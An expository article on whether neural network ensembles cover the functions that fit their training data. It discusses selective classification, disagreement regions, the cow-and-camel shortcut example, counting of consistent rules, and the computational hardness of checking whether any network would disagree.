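# How well neural network ensembles span the set of functions that fit the training data

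## What does it mean for an ensemble to span the functions that fit the data?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models built for the same task, whose outputs a user averages or compares. The members are often neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. Averaging the members' outputs often gives better predictions than a single network does. A user who compares the outputs treats the prediction as doubtful when they differ, and tends to treat the question as settled by the training data when they are all the same.

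Even when all members of an ensemble agree on an answer, the training data may not determine that answer. A great many functions usually fit a given set of examples, and an ensemble contains only a handful of them. A function outside the ensemble could fit the examples equally well and give a different answer. An ensemble spans the functions that fit the data to the extent that its members represent the variety among those functions.

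### One training set, several functions

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives an example in which every training photograph of a cow has grass in the background and every photograph of a camel has sand. A function that classifies by the animal and one that classifies by the background both label every training photograph correctly. On a photograph of a cow in a desert, the first outputs "cow" and the second outputs "camel", and nothing in the training photographs favours either answer.

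The model class is the set of functions that a learning algorithm can produce, for example every function that one network architecture can compute under some setting of its weights. A function in that class is data-consistent if it fits the training data, exactly or within a stated tolerance, and the version space is the set of all data-consistent functions. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two data-consistent functions give different answers. If the model class contains only the animal classifier and the background classifier, the cow in the desert is in the disagreement region, but a new photograph of a cow in a meadow is outside it.

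Both sets depend on the class. Suppose that no training photograph was taken after dusk, and that we add to the class a function that classifies daylight photographs by the animal and outputs "camel" for any photograph taken after dusk. This function fits the data, so the disagreement region now also includes photographs of cows in a meadow at night. If the class is unrestricted, the region includes every input outside the training set, because any function that fits the data can be changed at that one input and still fit.

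### What agreement across the whole version space guarantees

Suppose that the training labels contain no errors and that the class includes the true function, which gives the correct label for every input. The true function then fits the training data, so it lies in the version space. If every function in the version space gives the same answer on a new input, that answer is correct, because the true function gives it too. This holds for any new input, even a photograph taken in conditions that never occurred in training.

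El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, turned this argument into a rule they call the consistent selective strategy. The learner picks any function that fits the training data, outputs that function's answer wherever the whole version space agrees, and abstains everywhere else. The answers it gives are certain to be correct, whereas most guarantees in learning theory hold only with high probability.

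They also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee answers more inputs. Suppose a rule answers on an input where two functions that fit the data differ, and its answer matches one of them. If the other function were the true one, the training data could have been exactly the same, and the rule would have given the same answer and been wrong. A rule that is guaranteed never to be wrong must therefore abstain on the entire disagreement region.

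How much is left to answer depends heavily on the size of the class. For k functions and m training examples, drawn from the same distribution as the new inputs, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the strategy answers at least this share of new inputs:

1 − (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 100 functions, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the share is about 93%. With 10,000 functions, the formula gives no guarantee until there are about 7,000 examples. The formula depends on k itself, rather than on the logarithm of k as in ordinary learning theory, where the learner must answer everything but may make some errors. A matching negative result shows that this dependence on k is unavoidable for some classes and distributions.

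For infinite classes, the answered region can be effectively empty. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example with straight-line classifiers in the plane, where all inputs lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other, one for each label. Because the arcs are curved, a line running almost along the tangent at a new point on the right-hand arc can separate that point from every training point on the same arc and group it with the left-hand arc. Another line that fits the data groups the point with its own arc. The same is true of practically every new point, however many training examples the learner has, so the strategy abstains with probability one. The arcs are a worst case, and El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that straight-line classifiers get a useful guarantee for a mixture of Gaussian clouds.

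*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a similar demand for a learner that receives inputs one at a time. In knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning, an adversary picks the true function from the class and picks the inputs. For each input, the learner must output either an accurate answer or "I don't know". If it outputs "I don't know", it sees the label. The number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a fixed bound.

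For a finite class and noise-free labels, Li and colleagues meet the demand by keeping a list of the version space. On each input, their algorithm evaluates every function still on the list. If all of them agree, it outputs their shared answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", observes the label and removes every function that the label contradicts. Each "I don't know" removes at least one function, so with a class of k functions the algorithm abstains at most k − 1 times. Their example is a bar where one regular starts fights and another prevents them. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the algorithm abstains at most 89 times, although 1,024 different crowds could turn up.

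Other classes can require far more abstentions. For rules that require several of n yes-or-no properties to hold at once, a KWIK learner may need to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times, while a learner that is free to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* that the KWIK bound can grow as large as the set of possible inputs. They study a milder setting in which an adversary inserts arbitrary inputs into a stream of ordinary ones, and the learner is not penalized for abstaining on the inserted inputs. A proof in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), which studies the same kind of problem, still uses the older argument that a prediction outside the disagreement region must be correct.

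All of these guarantees assume that the class contains the true function. If the class contained only background classifiers, every function in the version space would label the cow in the desert a camel, and the unanimous answer would be wrong. The assumption is false if no function in the class fits the labels, but it can also be false when some function does, because a wrong function may fit all the data seen so far. A larger class is more likely to contain the true function, but it also adds functions that can disagree, so the learner has to abstain more often.

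*The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) covers the case where no function in the class is perfect. It replaces the version space with the set of all functions whose training error is within a calculated margin of the lowest. With high probability, this set contains the best function in the class, so when all the functions in it agree on an input, their answer matches the best function's, though that answer may still be wrong.

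### A finite substitute for the version space

The version space of a deep network is far too large to check one function at a time. Training one network and finding where its output falls between the two labels can miss parts of the disagreement region, because it measures the uncertainty of only one setting of the weights, while the disagreement region depends on the differences among all settings that fit. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, tried this single-network method on small networks that had to learn a shape made of two separate triangles. In one run, the initial random examples happened to include none from inside the right-hand triangle. The network's uncertain region lay entirely in the left half of the picture, and after ten rounds of requesting new labels from inside that region, the procedure had still not found the right-hand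 triangle.

Cohn and colleagues therefore trained two networks on the same examples. They pushed one to label as much of the remaining space as possible as negative and the other to label as much as possible as positive, then requested labels for points where the two disagreed. On the triangles, this method beat both random sampling and the single-network method. They expected trouble with larger networks, where the disagreement region can cover the whole input space until the network has learned the task well.

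The common substitute today is the deep ensemble, a set of networks with the same architecture trained independently on the same data from different random seeds. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples, so the networks may compute different functions. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) credits Lakshminarayanan and colleagues with popularising the method in 2017 as a more scalable alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which work with a probability distribution over weights. For numerical outputs, the members' mean usually serves as the prediction and their spread as the measure of uncertainty.

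If two ensemble members fit the data but differ on an input, that input is in the disagreement region by definition. If all members agree, the input may still be in the region, because some function outside the ensemble may fit the data and disagree with them. When such a function exists, the members' agreement is called false agreement.

Five networks that all classify by background would agree that a cow in the desert is a camel. This is a realistic worry, because training tends to settle on the simplest cue that predicts the label, and changing the random seed does not remove that tendency. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) makes the same point about numerical predictions from networks that stand in for engineering simulations: members that converge to highly correlated solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.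 Agreement can also be false when the shared prediction is correct. Five networks that classify by the animal would correctly agree that the cow is a cow, but their agreement would still be false, because the background classifier also fits the training data and gives a different answer.

In simple settings, it is possible to prove a bound on some of an ensemble's errors. In *Derivative free optimization via repeated classification*, Hashimoto, Yadlowsky and Duchi (2018) approximated the consistent selective strategy with a set of linear classifiers, each fitted to a randomly reweighted copy of the training data. The ensemble abstained unless all the classifiers agreed. Under regularity conditions, they bounded the probability that the classifiers unanimously predict positive when the true label is negative. The number of classifiers required grows only logarithmically with the inverse of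 the permitted failure probability.

But for the proof to work, Hashimoto and colleagues first have to stretch each classifier's deviation from the central fit by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. The stretch is needed because a random draw from a high-dimensional ball rarely lands near the edge in any particular direction, and the functions at the edge determine whether anything in the ball disagrees. So even in this setting, which is about as favorable for the theory as any, the proof relies on more spread than the random draws supply.

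### Two kinds of coverage

There are two ways to measure how well an ensemble spans the version space, and they can give very different results. Function coverage is the share of distinct data-consistent functions that some member matches. When those functions can't be listed, an experimenter can build known alternatives into the data, such as classifying images by the animal or by the background, and measure the share of those that some member matches. Disagreement coverage is the share of the disagreement region on which at least two members differ.

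A toy problem adapted from Lee and colleagues shows the difference. The inputs are points in a square, with coordinates x1 and x2 that each run from −1 to 1. The training data fill the upper-left quadrant, where every label is negative, and the lower-right quadrant, where every label is positive. Each classifier is a straight line through the origin and outputs "positive" when a·x1 − b·x2 is above zero, for some numbers a and b. To fit the data, neither a nor b may be negative, and at least one must be above zero. The boundaries that fit are therefore the infinitely many lines at angles from 0 to 90 degrees to the horizontal axis.

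Two of these classifiers are "x1 above 0", with a vertical boundary, and "x2 below 0", with a horizontal one. In the upper-right quadrant, "x1 above 0" outputs "positive" and "x2 below 0" outputs "negative", and in the lower-left quadrant the outputs are reversed. These two quadrants make up the whole disagreement region. Elsewhere x1 and −x2 have the same sign, so a·x1 − b·x2 also has that sign and every line that fits gives the same output. An ensemble of these two classifiers therefore has a disagreement coverage of 100%, but its function coverage is zero because it contains only two of infinitely many functions.

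Finding such a pair takes some luck or knowledge of the problem. The recipe of Cohn and colleagues would not distinguish it from other pairs, because every line through the origin assigns half of the square to each label, so no line is more "positive" than another.

Suppose an ensemble has a thousand lines, with boundaries spread from 40 to 50 degrees. Its members differ only in the wedge between the two outermost lines. In the upper-right quadrant, which has an area of 1, the 40-degree line meets the right edge at a height of tan 40°, or about 0.84. The triangle below that line has an area of about 0.42, as does the triangle above the 50-degree line, which leaves about 0.16 for the wedge. The lower-left quadrant is a mirror image. The members therefore disagree on 16% of the disagreement region and agree on the other 84%, where some other lines that fit the data would disagree with them.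 If the true rule is "x1 above 0", all thousand members are wrong on 42% of the region.

If the boundaries are restricted to whole degrees, 91 lines fit the data, so function coverage can be counted. The vertical and horizontal pair has a function coverage of 2% and a disagreement coverage of 100%, while the eleven lines from 40 to 50 degrees have a function coverage of 12% and a disagreement coverage of 16%. An ensemble with complete function coverage also has complete disagreement coverage, because any two functions that differ on an input are both represented in it. But an ensemble can have complete disagreement coverage without complete function coverage, as the vertical and horizontal pair does.

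The right measure depends on the use. Someone who wants a warning about ambiguous inputs needs disagreement coverage, and the two axis lines are ideal for that. But Lee and colleagues also use a few extra labels to pick the best function out of the set, which works only if the set contains a good one. If the true boundary is the 45-degree diagonal, each axis line is wrong on half of the disagreement region, and extra labels can only help choose between them.

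Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear classifiers to differ on unlabelled points from all four quadrants, and report that the resulting boundaries "span" the linear classifiers consistent with the data, including the diagonal. Twenty lines cannot exactly match infinitely many, so "span" must mean that every line that fits the data is close to one of the 20. If the 20 boundaries were evenly spaced from 0 to 90 degrees, every such line would be within 2.4 degrees of one of them. Independently trained models did much worse in a three-dimensional version of the task. They all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three inputs, which in two dimensions would correspond to lines clustered near the diagonal.

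## How many functions fit the data, and how many members would cover them?

A neural network can compute far more varied functions than the straight lines in the toy problem, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and replaced every label with a random one. Several image networks still reached a training accuracy of 99% to 100%. On new images their accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks fitted every mixture perfectly.

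The mixtures suggest a way to construct a function that fits the training data and has almost any behaviour on new inputs. We can train a network on the original training images with their true labels, plus some new images with labels we choose freely. If the network fits the combined set, it fits the original training data and gives the chosen labels on the new images.

### Counting the labellings

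Experiments can try only a few labellings, but Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2N + d weights can give any labels to any N distinct inputs, where d is the number of values that describe one input. In the proof, the network projects the inputs onto a line so that each lands at a different position. Each input has its own unit, whose output is zero to the left of a threshold and rises steadily to the right. The thresholds alternate with the inputs along the line, so each unit affects only its own input and those further right. One can therefore set the output weights from left to right, choosing each to give its input the right label without changing the outputs for earlier inputs.

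For all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, each cropped to 2,352 values, the formula gives 122,352 weights. The networks in the experiments had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. The theorem applies to only one kind of network, so for other architectures the evidence is that they fit random labels in practice.

If a network can fit the training data and still produce any labelling of n unseen inputs, the version space contains q^n labellings of those inputs, where q is the number of classes. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that is 10^10,000. Every unseen input is then in the disagreement region, as with an unrestricted class, so El-Yaniv and Wiener's consistent selective strategy would abstain on all of them.

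A vote among all the functions that fit the training data would not help, since each class would receive the same number of votes on each unseen input. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, give an example using rules that assign 0 or 1 to strings of seven bits. After training on 64 of the 128 possible strings, a learner still has 2^64 functions to choose from, or about 18 billion billion. If it picks one at random, it does no better than chance on the other 64 strings.

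Complete function coverage would take 2^64 members, one for each function. An ensemble would still need at least 220 billion members to guarantee that one of them is at least 90% accurate on the 64 unseen strings, whatever the true function is. A member with that accuracy makes at most six errors, and about 83 million labellings lie within six errors of any given one, so each member covers only about 83 million of the 2^64 functions.

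Two members are enough for complete disagreement coverage. One can be any function that fits the data, and the other gives the same answers on the training data but the opposite answer on every unseen string. Because this pair disagrees on every new input, its disagreement can't distinguish one new input from another. An ensemble can usefully span the version space only after someone has restricted which functions that space includes.

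### Three ways to restrict the set

Every learning method has to favour some functions over others, because the data alone don't single out one of the functions that fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. A restriction removes functions from consideration, and a preference ranks the ones that remain.

One could restrict the size of the network or of its weights. Counting weights can be misleading, as Sterkenburg and colleagues illustrate with sine curves that have a single adjustable number, the frequency. For any n, there are n points on a line that these curves can separate into positive and negative in every possible way. A limit on the norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, comes closer to what is needed. Weight decay, a common training penalty, keeps the norm small, but at its usual strength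 it excludes too few functions. Most of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 still fitted random labels with weight decay on.

A tighter limit could exclude the arbitrary labellings. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues report that fitting the true training labels plus random labels on the test data takes a much larger norm than fitting the training labels alone. But it is hard to decide where to put the limit. On a set of handwritten digits, the smallest norm that fitted the data was about 220 for raw pixels and about 390 after a preprocessing step that halved the test error, so the same limit would be stricter for one representation of the images than for another. Error bounds based on norms are little help in choosing a limit, because they are typically vacuous for models that fit their training data perfectly, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note.

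A prior over functions keeps the whole version space but gives each function a probability. Mingard and colleagues define the prior as the probability that a network computes a given function when its weights are drawn at random. They estimated it from 100 million random draws and found that the probability falls roughly exponentially as functions become more complex. Even in a network with an unusually weak bias toward simple functions, they estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. Conditioning on the training data removes the functions that don't fit and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

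With a prior, what matters is how probable the data-consistent functions that disagree with the ensemble are, not just whether any exist. Most of the 2^64 functions in the seven-bit example would then have almost no weight. But the result is only as good as the prior. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them. They know of no theorem linking a single function's simplicity to its accuracy on new data without a further assumption about the problem. If the background is a simpler cue than the animal, a prior that favours simplicity will favour the background classifier, even though that classifier is wrong about the cow in the desert.

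The third option is to count only functions that use cues from a list, such as the animal's shape and the background. Lee and colleagues go part of the way by treating two functions as the same if they give the same answers on a chosen set of unlabelled inputs. That makes the set finite, but if the network can produce any labelling of those inputs, q^n possibilities remain. A list of cues reduces the number much further and leaves functions that a person can interpret. But an ensemble can cover everything on the list and still miss a cue that nobody thought to include.

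These restrictions suit different situations. A norm limit requires no knowledge of the cues, but checking whether some network under the limit disagrees is computationally hard. A prior is useful when rare alternatives matter less than common ones. A list suits experiments in which the researcher has built the ambiguity into the data and knows what to look for.

### Counting the rules that combine cues

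Even a few cues allow many functions, because a function can combine them. In the cow and camel training photographs, the animal's shape and the background each always indicate the correct label, "cow" or "camel".

Four rules fit these data. One classifies by shape and another by background. The AND rule outputs "cow" only if both cues indicate "cow", and the OR rule outputs "cow" if at least one does. Together, the four rules cover every possible way of labelling the two unseen combinations, cows on sand and camels on grass.

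The same argument works for k cues that each take two values and all match the label in training, which is a case of complete correlation for every cue on the list. There are 2^k patterns of cue values. Training shows only two of them, the one where every cue indicates "cow" and the one where every cue indicates "camel". The other 2^k − 2 patterns are unseen, and a rule can give either answer on each of them. The number of rules that fit is therefore

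2^(2^k − 2)

With three cues, there are 6 unseen patterns and 64 rules. With five cues, there are 30 unseen patterns and about 1.07 billion rules.

Two rules are nevertheless enough for complete disagreement coverage, regardless of the number of cues. On any unseen pattern, at least one cue indicates "cow" and at least one indicates "camel", so OR outputs "cow" and AND outputs "camel". With five cues, an ensemble of AND and OR has 100% disagreement coverage, but its function coverage is about two in a billion.

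If training picked rules uniformly at random, the ensemble would do almost as well. The chance that t random rules all give the same answer on an unseen pattern is 2^(1−t), whatever the number of cues. Five members would disagree on about 94% of the unseen patterns on average, and ten members on 99.8%. A small ensemble could therefore achieve high disagreement coverage however many rules there are. The obstacle is that training does not pick rules uniformly, and the members may all come from a small part of the version space.

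For example, suppose that each member uses just one cue, and that together the members use m of the k cues. They agree on a pattern whenever those m cues all have the same value. There are two choices for that shared value and 2^(k−m) ways to fill in the unused cues, which makes 2^(k−m+1) patterns. Two of these are the training patterns, so the number of unseen patterns on which the members falsely agree is

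2^(k−m+1) − 2

With five cues, the results are as follows.

| Cues used by the ensemble | Unseen patterns missed, out of 30 | Disagreement coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0% |
| 2 | 14 | 53% |
| 3 | 6 | 80% |
| 4 | 2 | 93% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% |

The number of members doesn't appear in the formula. A thousand networks that each use only shape or only background miss the same 14 patterns as two networks, one using each cue. Using more cues per member doesn't necessarily help either. If every member takes a majority vote of all five cues, they all compute the same function and miss all 30 patterns.

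The percentages weight all unseen patterns equally, but some may be much more common than others after deployment. Often just one cue changes, such as the background, while the others still match the label. With five cues, there are ten patterns of this kind. Members that use two of the cues between them disagree only if the changed cue is one of those two, so they detect 4 of the 10 patterns, a coverage of 40%, compared with 53% for all unseen patterns.

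### How many seeds it takes to find a rare cue

A deep ensemble can improve its coverage only if some of its seeds lead to different functions. If each seed independently finds a given cue with probability p, the chance that at least one of N members finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, an ensemble of five has about a 5% chance of including the cue. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 members, because 0.99^299 is just below 0.05. If p is 0.1%, it takes 2,995 members. For small p, the number of members needed grows in proportion to 1/p.

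In the five-cue example, suppose that most seeds find one of two common cues, and that each of the other three cues turns up in 1% of seeds. Each seed then has a 3% chance of finding a rare cue, so 99 members give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Adding that cue to the two common ones raises disagreement coverage from 53% to 80%. A 95% chance of finding all three rare cues takes about 400 members.

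*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to explain why language models tend to repeat themselves when proposing hypotheses. In its tests, the complete list of hypotheses that fit the observations was known. The models often proposed valid hypotheses but found a smaller share of the list as it grew longer. The paper also derives a limit that applies to any source of independent draws. If K common functions have a combined probability of α, then N draws produce on average at most K + N(1 − α) distinct functions, and a function with zero probability never appears. For example, when two functions account for 99% of the probability, a hundred draws produce at most three distinct functions on average.

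One experiment gives an idea of how rare a rule can be. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, a common type of neural network, to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, and the nesting rule also requires them to be properly nested. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The researchers then tested the networks on strings with equal counts but improper nesting, which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

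All 270 networks had at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training. On the test strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule every time, but only three followed the nesting rule every time. If each new network had a 3 in 270 chance of always following the nesting rule, an ensemble would need 269 networks to have a 95% chance of including one that did. If a network only has to follow the nesting rule on at least 90% of the test strings, 28 of the 270 qualify, and an ensemble of 28 networks would have the same 95% chance of including one.

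These are rough estimates, partly because the networks also differed in depth, number of attention heads and weight decay, whereas a deep ensemble varies only the seed. Depth mattered a great deal, since none of the 90 single-layer networks learned the nesting rule. An ensemble of single-layer networks might therefore never include that rule, however many members it had.

### Many different functions, none better than chance

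Instead of waiting for rare seeds, one can train the members to differ from one another, but even a large set of very different functions need not include a good one. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove this for n unseen points and two classes by constructing 2n − 1 functions, any two of which agree on at most half of the points and none of which has an accuracy above 50%. All of these functions can fit the training data if the network can produce any labelling of the unseen points.

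The construction starts from a Hadamard code, a list of 2n strings of n bits in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. For n = 2, the strings are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each string gives two strings of twice the length, the string written twice and the string followed by a copy with every bit flipped. For n = 4, this gives 0000, 0101, 1010, 1111, 0011, 0110, 1001 and 1100. Repeating the step gives a code for every power of two. Codes also exist for many other multiples of four, but not for every n, so the result applies only when there is a code whose length equals the number of points.

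Each string is a possible labelling of the n points. If the true labelling is 0001, it differs from the first string, 0000, only in the last position, so we can make the first string the true labelling by reversing the last bit of every string. Any two strings still differ in at least half of their positions, because reversing the same position in both does not change whether they differ there. Each of the other strings therefore gets at least half of the points wrong. Removing the true labelling leaves seven functions, six with an accuracy of 50% and one with an accuracy of zero.

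The same argument works for any true labelling. For the 64 unseen strings in the seven-bit example, it gives 127 functions that differ widely from one another, none of which is more accurate than a coin toss. Benoit and colleagues prove a similar result for q classes when q is prime and n is a power of q. There are then qn − 1 functions, any two of which agree on at most a fraction 1/q of the points, and none has an accuracy above 1/q.

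This rules out any guarantee based only on the members fitting the training data, pairs of members having low agreement, and the set having up to 2n − 1 members. A user who labels extra points to pick the best member of such a set may find that none is good. The result does not imply that training will produce such a poor set. In practice, training makes some functions more likely than others, and Benoit and colleagues conclude that methods that seek different functions depend on this bias to find a useful one.

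Removing the true labelling does not affect disagreement coverage. A Hadamard code contains the opposite of every string in it, so every remaining string except the opposite of the true labelling still has its partner. In the example with four points, 0100 and 1011 both remain, and they differ on every point. The seven functions therefore have a disagreement coverage of 100%, and their disagreement would warn a user about every ambiguous point, even though none of them predicts the answers well.

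## Can one compute whether any network that fits the data would disagree on an input?

When all members of an ensemble agree on an input, one could try to check directly whether their agreement is false by searching all settings of the weights for a network that fits the training data but disagrees. Given an architecture, a training set S, an input x and a label y, the question is whether any weights make the network fit S and output y at x. For example, if every member labels the cow in the desert "camel", we would ask whether some weights fit all the training photographs and output "cow" for this one.

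### Disagreement is as hard as fitting

Weights fit S and output y at x exactly when they fit S plus one extra example, x with the label y. Any method that decides whether a network can fit a training set can therefore also decide whether networks that fit S disagree on x. With two labels, this takes two checks, one with x labeled "cow" and one with x labeled "camel". If both sets can be fitted, x is in the disagreement region. If only one can, every data-consistent function gives x that label. Given a trained network that fits S, only the other label needs checking, or the other q − 1 labels when there are q classes.

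Conversely, a fast method for answering this question would give a fast way to decide whether a network can fit a training set. We start with an empty set, which any weights fit, and add the examples one at a time. Before adding each example, we ask whether some network that fits the current set also gives the new example its label. If the answer is always "yes", the network can fit the whole training set. If it is ever "no", no weights fit the examples up to that point, so none fit the whole set. This takes at most n questions for n examples.

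Starting from a fitted network does not help in the worst case. If a method needs a fitted network and returns a new one whenever its answer is "yes", each step above supplies the network that the next step needs, so the method would still solve the fitting problem from scratch.

### How hard it is to fit a small network

A standard technique called linear programming can quickly decide whether any weights let a single linear classifier fit the data. Blum and Rivest proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that the same question is NP-complete for a network with two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method always finds one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of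 the problem.

The proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle into a training set. The puzzle is to divide a set of items into two parts so that no group on a given list lies entirely in one part. Each item becomes a negative example with only its own input switched on. Each group becomes a positive example with the inputs of all its items switched on, and the example with every input off is also positive. Six more examples force the network to output "positive" only where both hidden units do. Each item must therefore be separated from the all-off example by at least one hidden unit. No unit can separate all the items of a group, because it would then also separate the group's own example, which is positive. Any weights that fit the examples therefore give a solution to the puzzle, in which each item is assigned to a unit that separates it.

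Blum and Rivest point out that a different network may be easy to train on the same examples. For one variant of their network, they show that a linear classifier that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit every training set that the variant can fit. This helps someone who wants a good predictor, but it only partly answers the question about disagreement. If all such classifiers that fit the data agree on x, so do all the functions the variant can compute that fit the data, but if the classifiers disagree, the disagreement may come from a function that the variant cannot compute.

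*Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. Fitting such a network exactly to numerical labels is NP-hard even when each data point has only two input features, provided that the number of hidden units can grow with the data.

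The proof uses training sets that only a finite number of functions fit. Groups of examples force the output to be zero except along straight ridges, each built from four ReLUs, and each ridge can point in only two or three directions. A ridge with two possible directions represents a variable, which is either true or false. A ridge with three possible directions represents a clause, which contains three variables and requires exactly one of them to be true. In an illustration with five variables and three clauses, the network has 32 hidden units, and 2^5 × 3^3 = 864 functions fit these groups of examples. Nine further examples link the clauses to the variables and leave two of the 864. With many variables and clauses, deciding whether any function remains is as hard as deciding whether all the clauses can be satisfied at once.

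Keeping the hidden layer small doesn't help much if there are many inputs. The best exact algorithm that Froese and Hertrich cite takes on the order of 2^k · n^(dk) steps for k hidden units, d inputs and n examples, times a polynomial factor. With four hidden units and 1,000 examples, that is about 10^25 steps for two inputs and 10^121 for ten, before counting the polynomial factor. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, they proved that even with four hidden units, the exponent of n has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

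Fitting can be even harder when the network has several outputs. In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved that it is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. Such problems are called complete for the existential theory of the reals, or ∃ℝ-complete, and most researchers believe they are strictly harder than NP-complete problems. Abrahamsen and colleagues give the example of finding the smallest square that holds eleven unit squares without overlap. A system of modest size describes this problem, but at the time mathematicians knew only that the side was between about 3.788 and 3.878.

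The proof by Abrahamsen and colleagues relies on a network with specially chosen connections. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues removed that condition in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022). They also showed that some training sets of whole numbers can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights, so a search through a finite list of candidate weights could miss every solution. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), the problem might be undecidable for non-algebraic activation functions such as the sigmoid, meaning that no algorithm could answer it correctly for every training set.

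The results hold under the following conditions. Each network has one hidden layer and must fit the data with zero error.

| Source | Network | Data | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Rivest | n inputs, 2 hidden threshold units, 1 threshold output | Yes-or-no inputs, number of examples proportional to n | NP-complete |
| Froese and Hertrich | 2 inputs, a growing number of hidden ReLUs, 1 output | Numerical labels | NP-hard |
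| Abrahamsen and colleagues | Units that output their weighted sum unchanged, 3 outputs, specially chosen connections | Inputs and labels all 0 or 1 | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 2 inputs, hidden ReLUs, 2 outputs, fully connected | 13 different labels, number of examples proportional to hidden units | ∃ℝ-complete |

### What the worst case leaves open

These theorems concern the hardest training sets, and a set of cow and camel photographs may not be one of them. In practice, gradient descent fits networks with millions of weights, although usually without a guarantee of success. Abrahamsen and colleagues leave open whether it is hard to get within a small margin of the lowest possible error. Allowing a fixed total error does not make the worst case easier, because one can add contradictory examples that use up the allowance.

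Fitting becomes easy when the network is large enough to memorise the data. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) describes a simple method that works when there are at least as many hidden units as training examples. The method sets the hidden units' weights at random and leaves them fixed. The hidden layer's outputs for the different examples are then normally linearly independent, so some choice of output weights produces any labels, and finding those weights is a convex problem that computers can solve efficiently. With one more hidden unit than training examples, the same method can also fit any label at x. Some network that fits the data will then always disagree at x, so checking whether one exists is uninformative. The same is true for the networks that fitted random labels in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

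The question is more informative when asked about a restricted class of networks, but limiting the number of hidden units is often the wrong restriction. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) found that 32 hidden units were enough to fit a standard set of handwritten digits perfectly, yet the error on new digits kept falling with more units. A limit of 32 would therefore exclude the networks that predicted best. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that training favours networks with a small norm, and that most of the other ways a large network could fit the training data perfectly would give very poor predictions on new data.

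Limiting the norm instead of the number of units may also make the computation easier in some cases. Froese and Hertrich cite a result by Pilanci and Ergen that training a very wide network with one hidden layer and a penalty on its weights is a convex problem, which can be solved in polynomial time when the number of inputs per example is fixed. That might make an exact check feasible for data with a few inputs per example, but photographs have thousands.

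### Checking a fixed network is a different problem

Programs called verifiers can prove that a given network never produces a forbidden output on a specified range of inputs. A verifier could search for inputs on which two ensemble members differ, but it could not rule out that a network outside the ensemble disagrees with both, because that network's weights are unknown.

In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) explains why unknown weights make such problems harder. In a fixed ReLU network, each unit multiplies unknown values by known weights, so the conditions are linear on each piece of the network's function. If the weights are also unknown, each unit multiplies unknowns together, so the conditions become polynomial. Wurm proves that this change alone can make verification ∃ℝ-complete, even for networks whose units output their weighted sum unchanged,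 which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed. The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete when each weight may vary only within a very small interval, so searching only near a trained network's weights may also be hard.

### Retraining with the flipped label

A practical test is to add the input x to the training set with a different label from the one the ensemble gives it, retrain, and check whether the network fits both the new label and the original examples. If it does, the retrained network is a function that fits the data and disagrees with the ensemble, and running it confirms this. If it doesn't, there may still be such a function that training failed to find. Repeating the test with more seeds makes success more likely, but no number of failures proves that every network that fits the data agrees with the ensemble on x. Proving that requires an exhaustive search, which is feasible only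 for some simpler classes of model.

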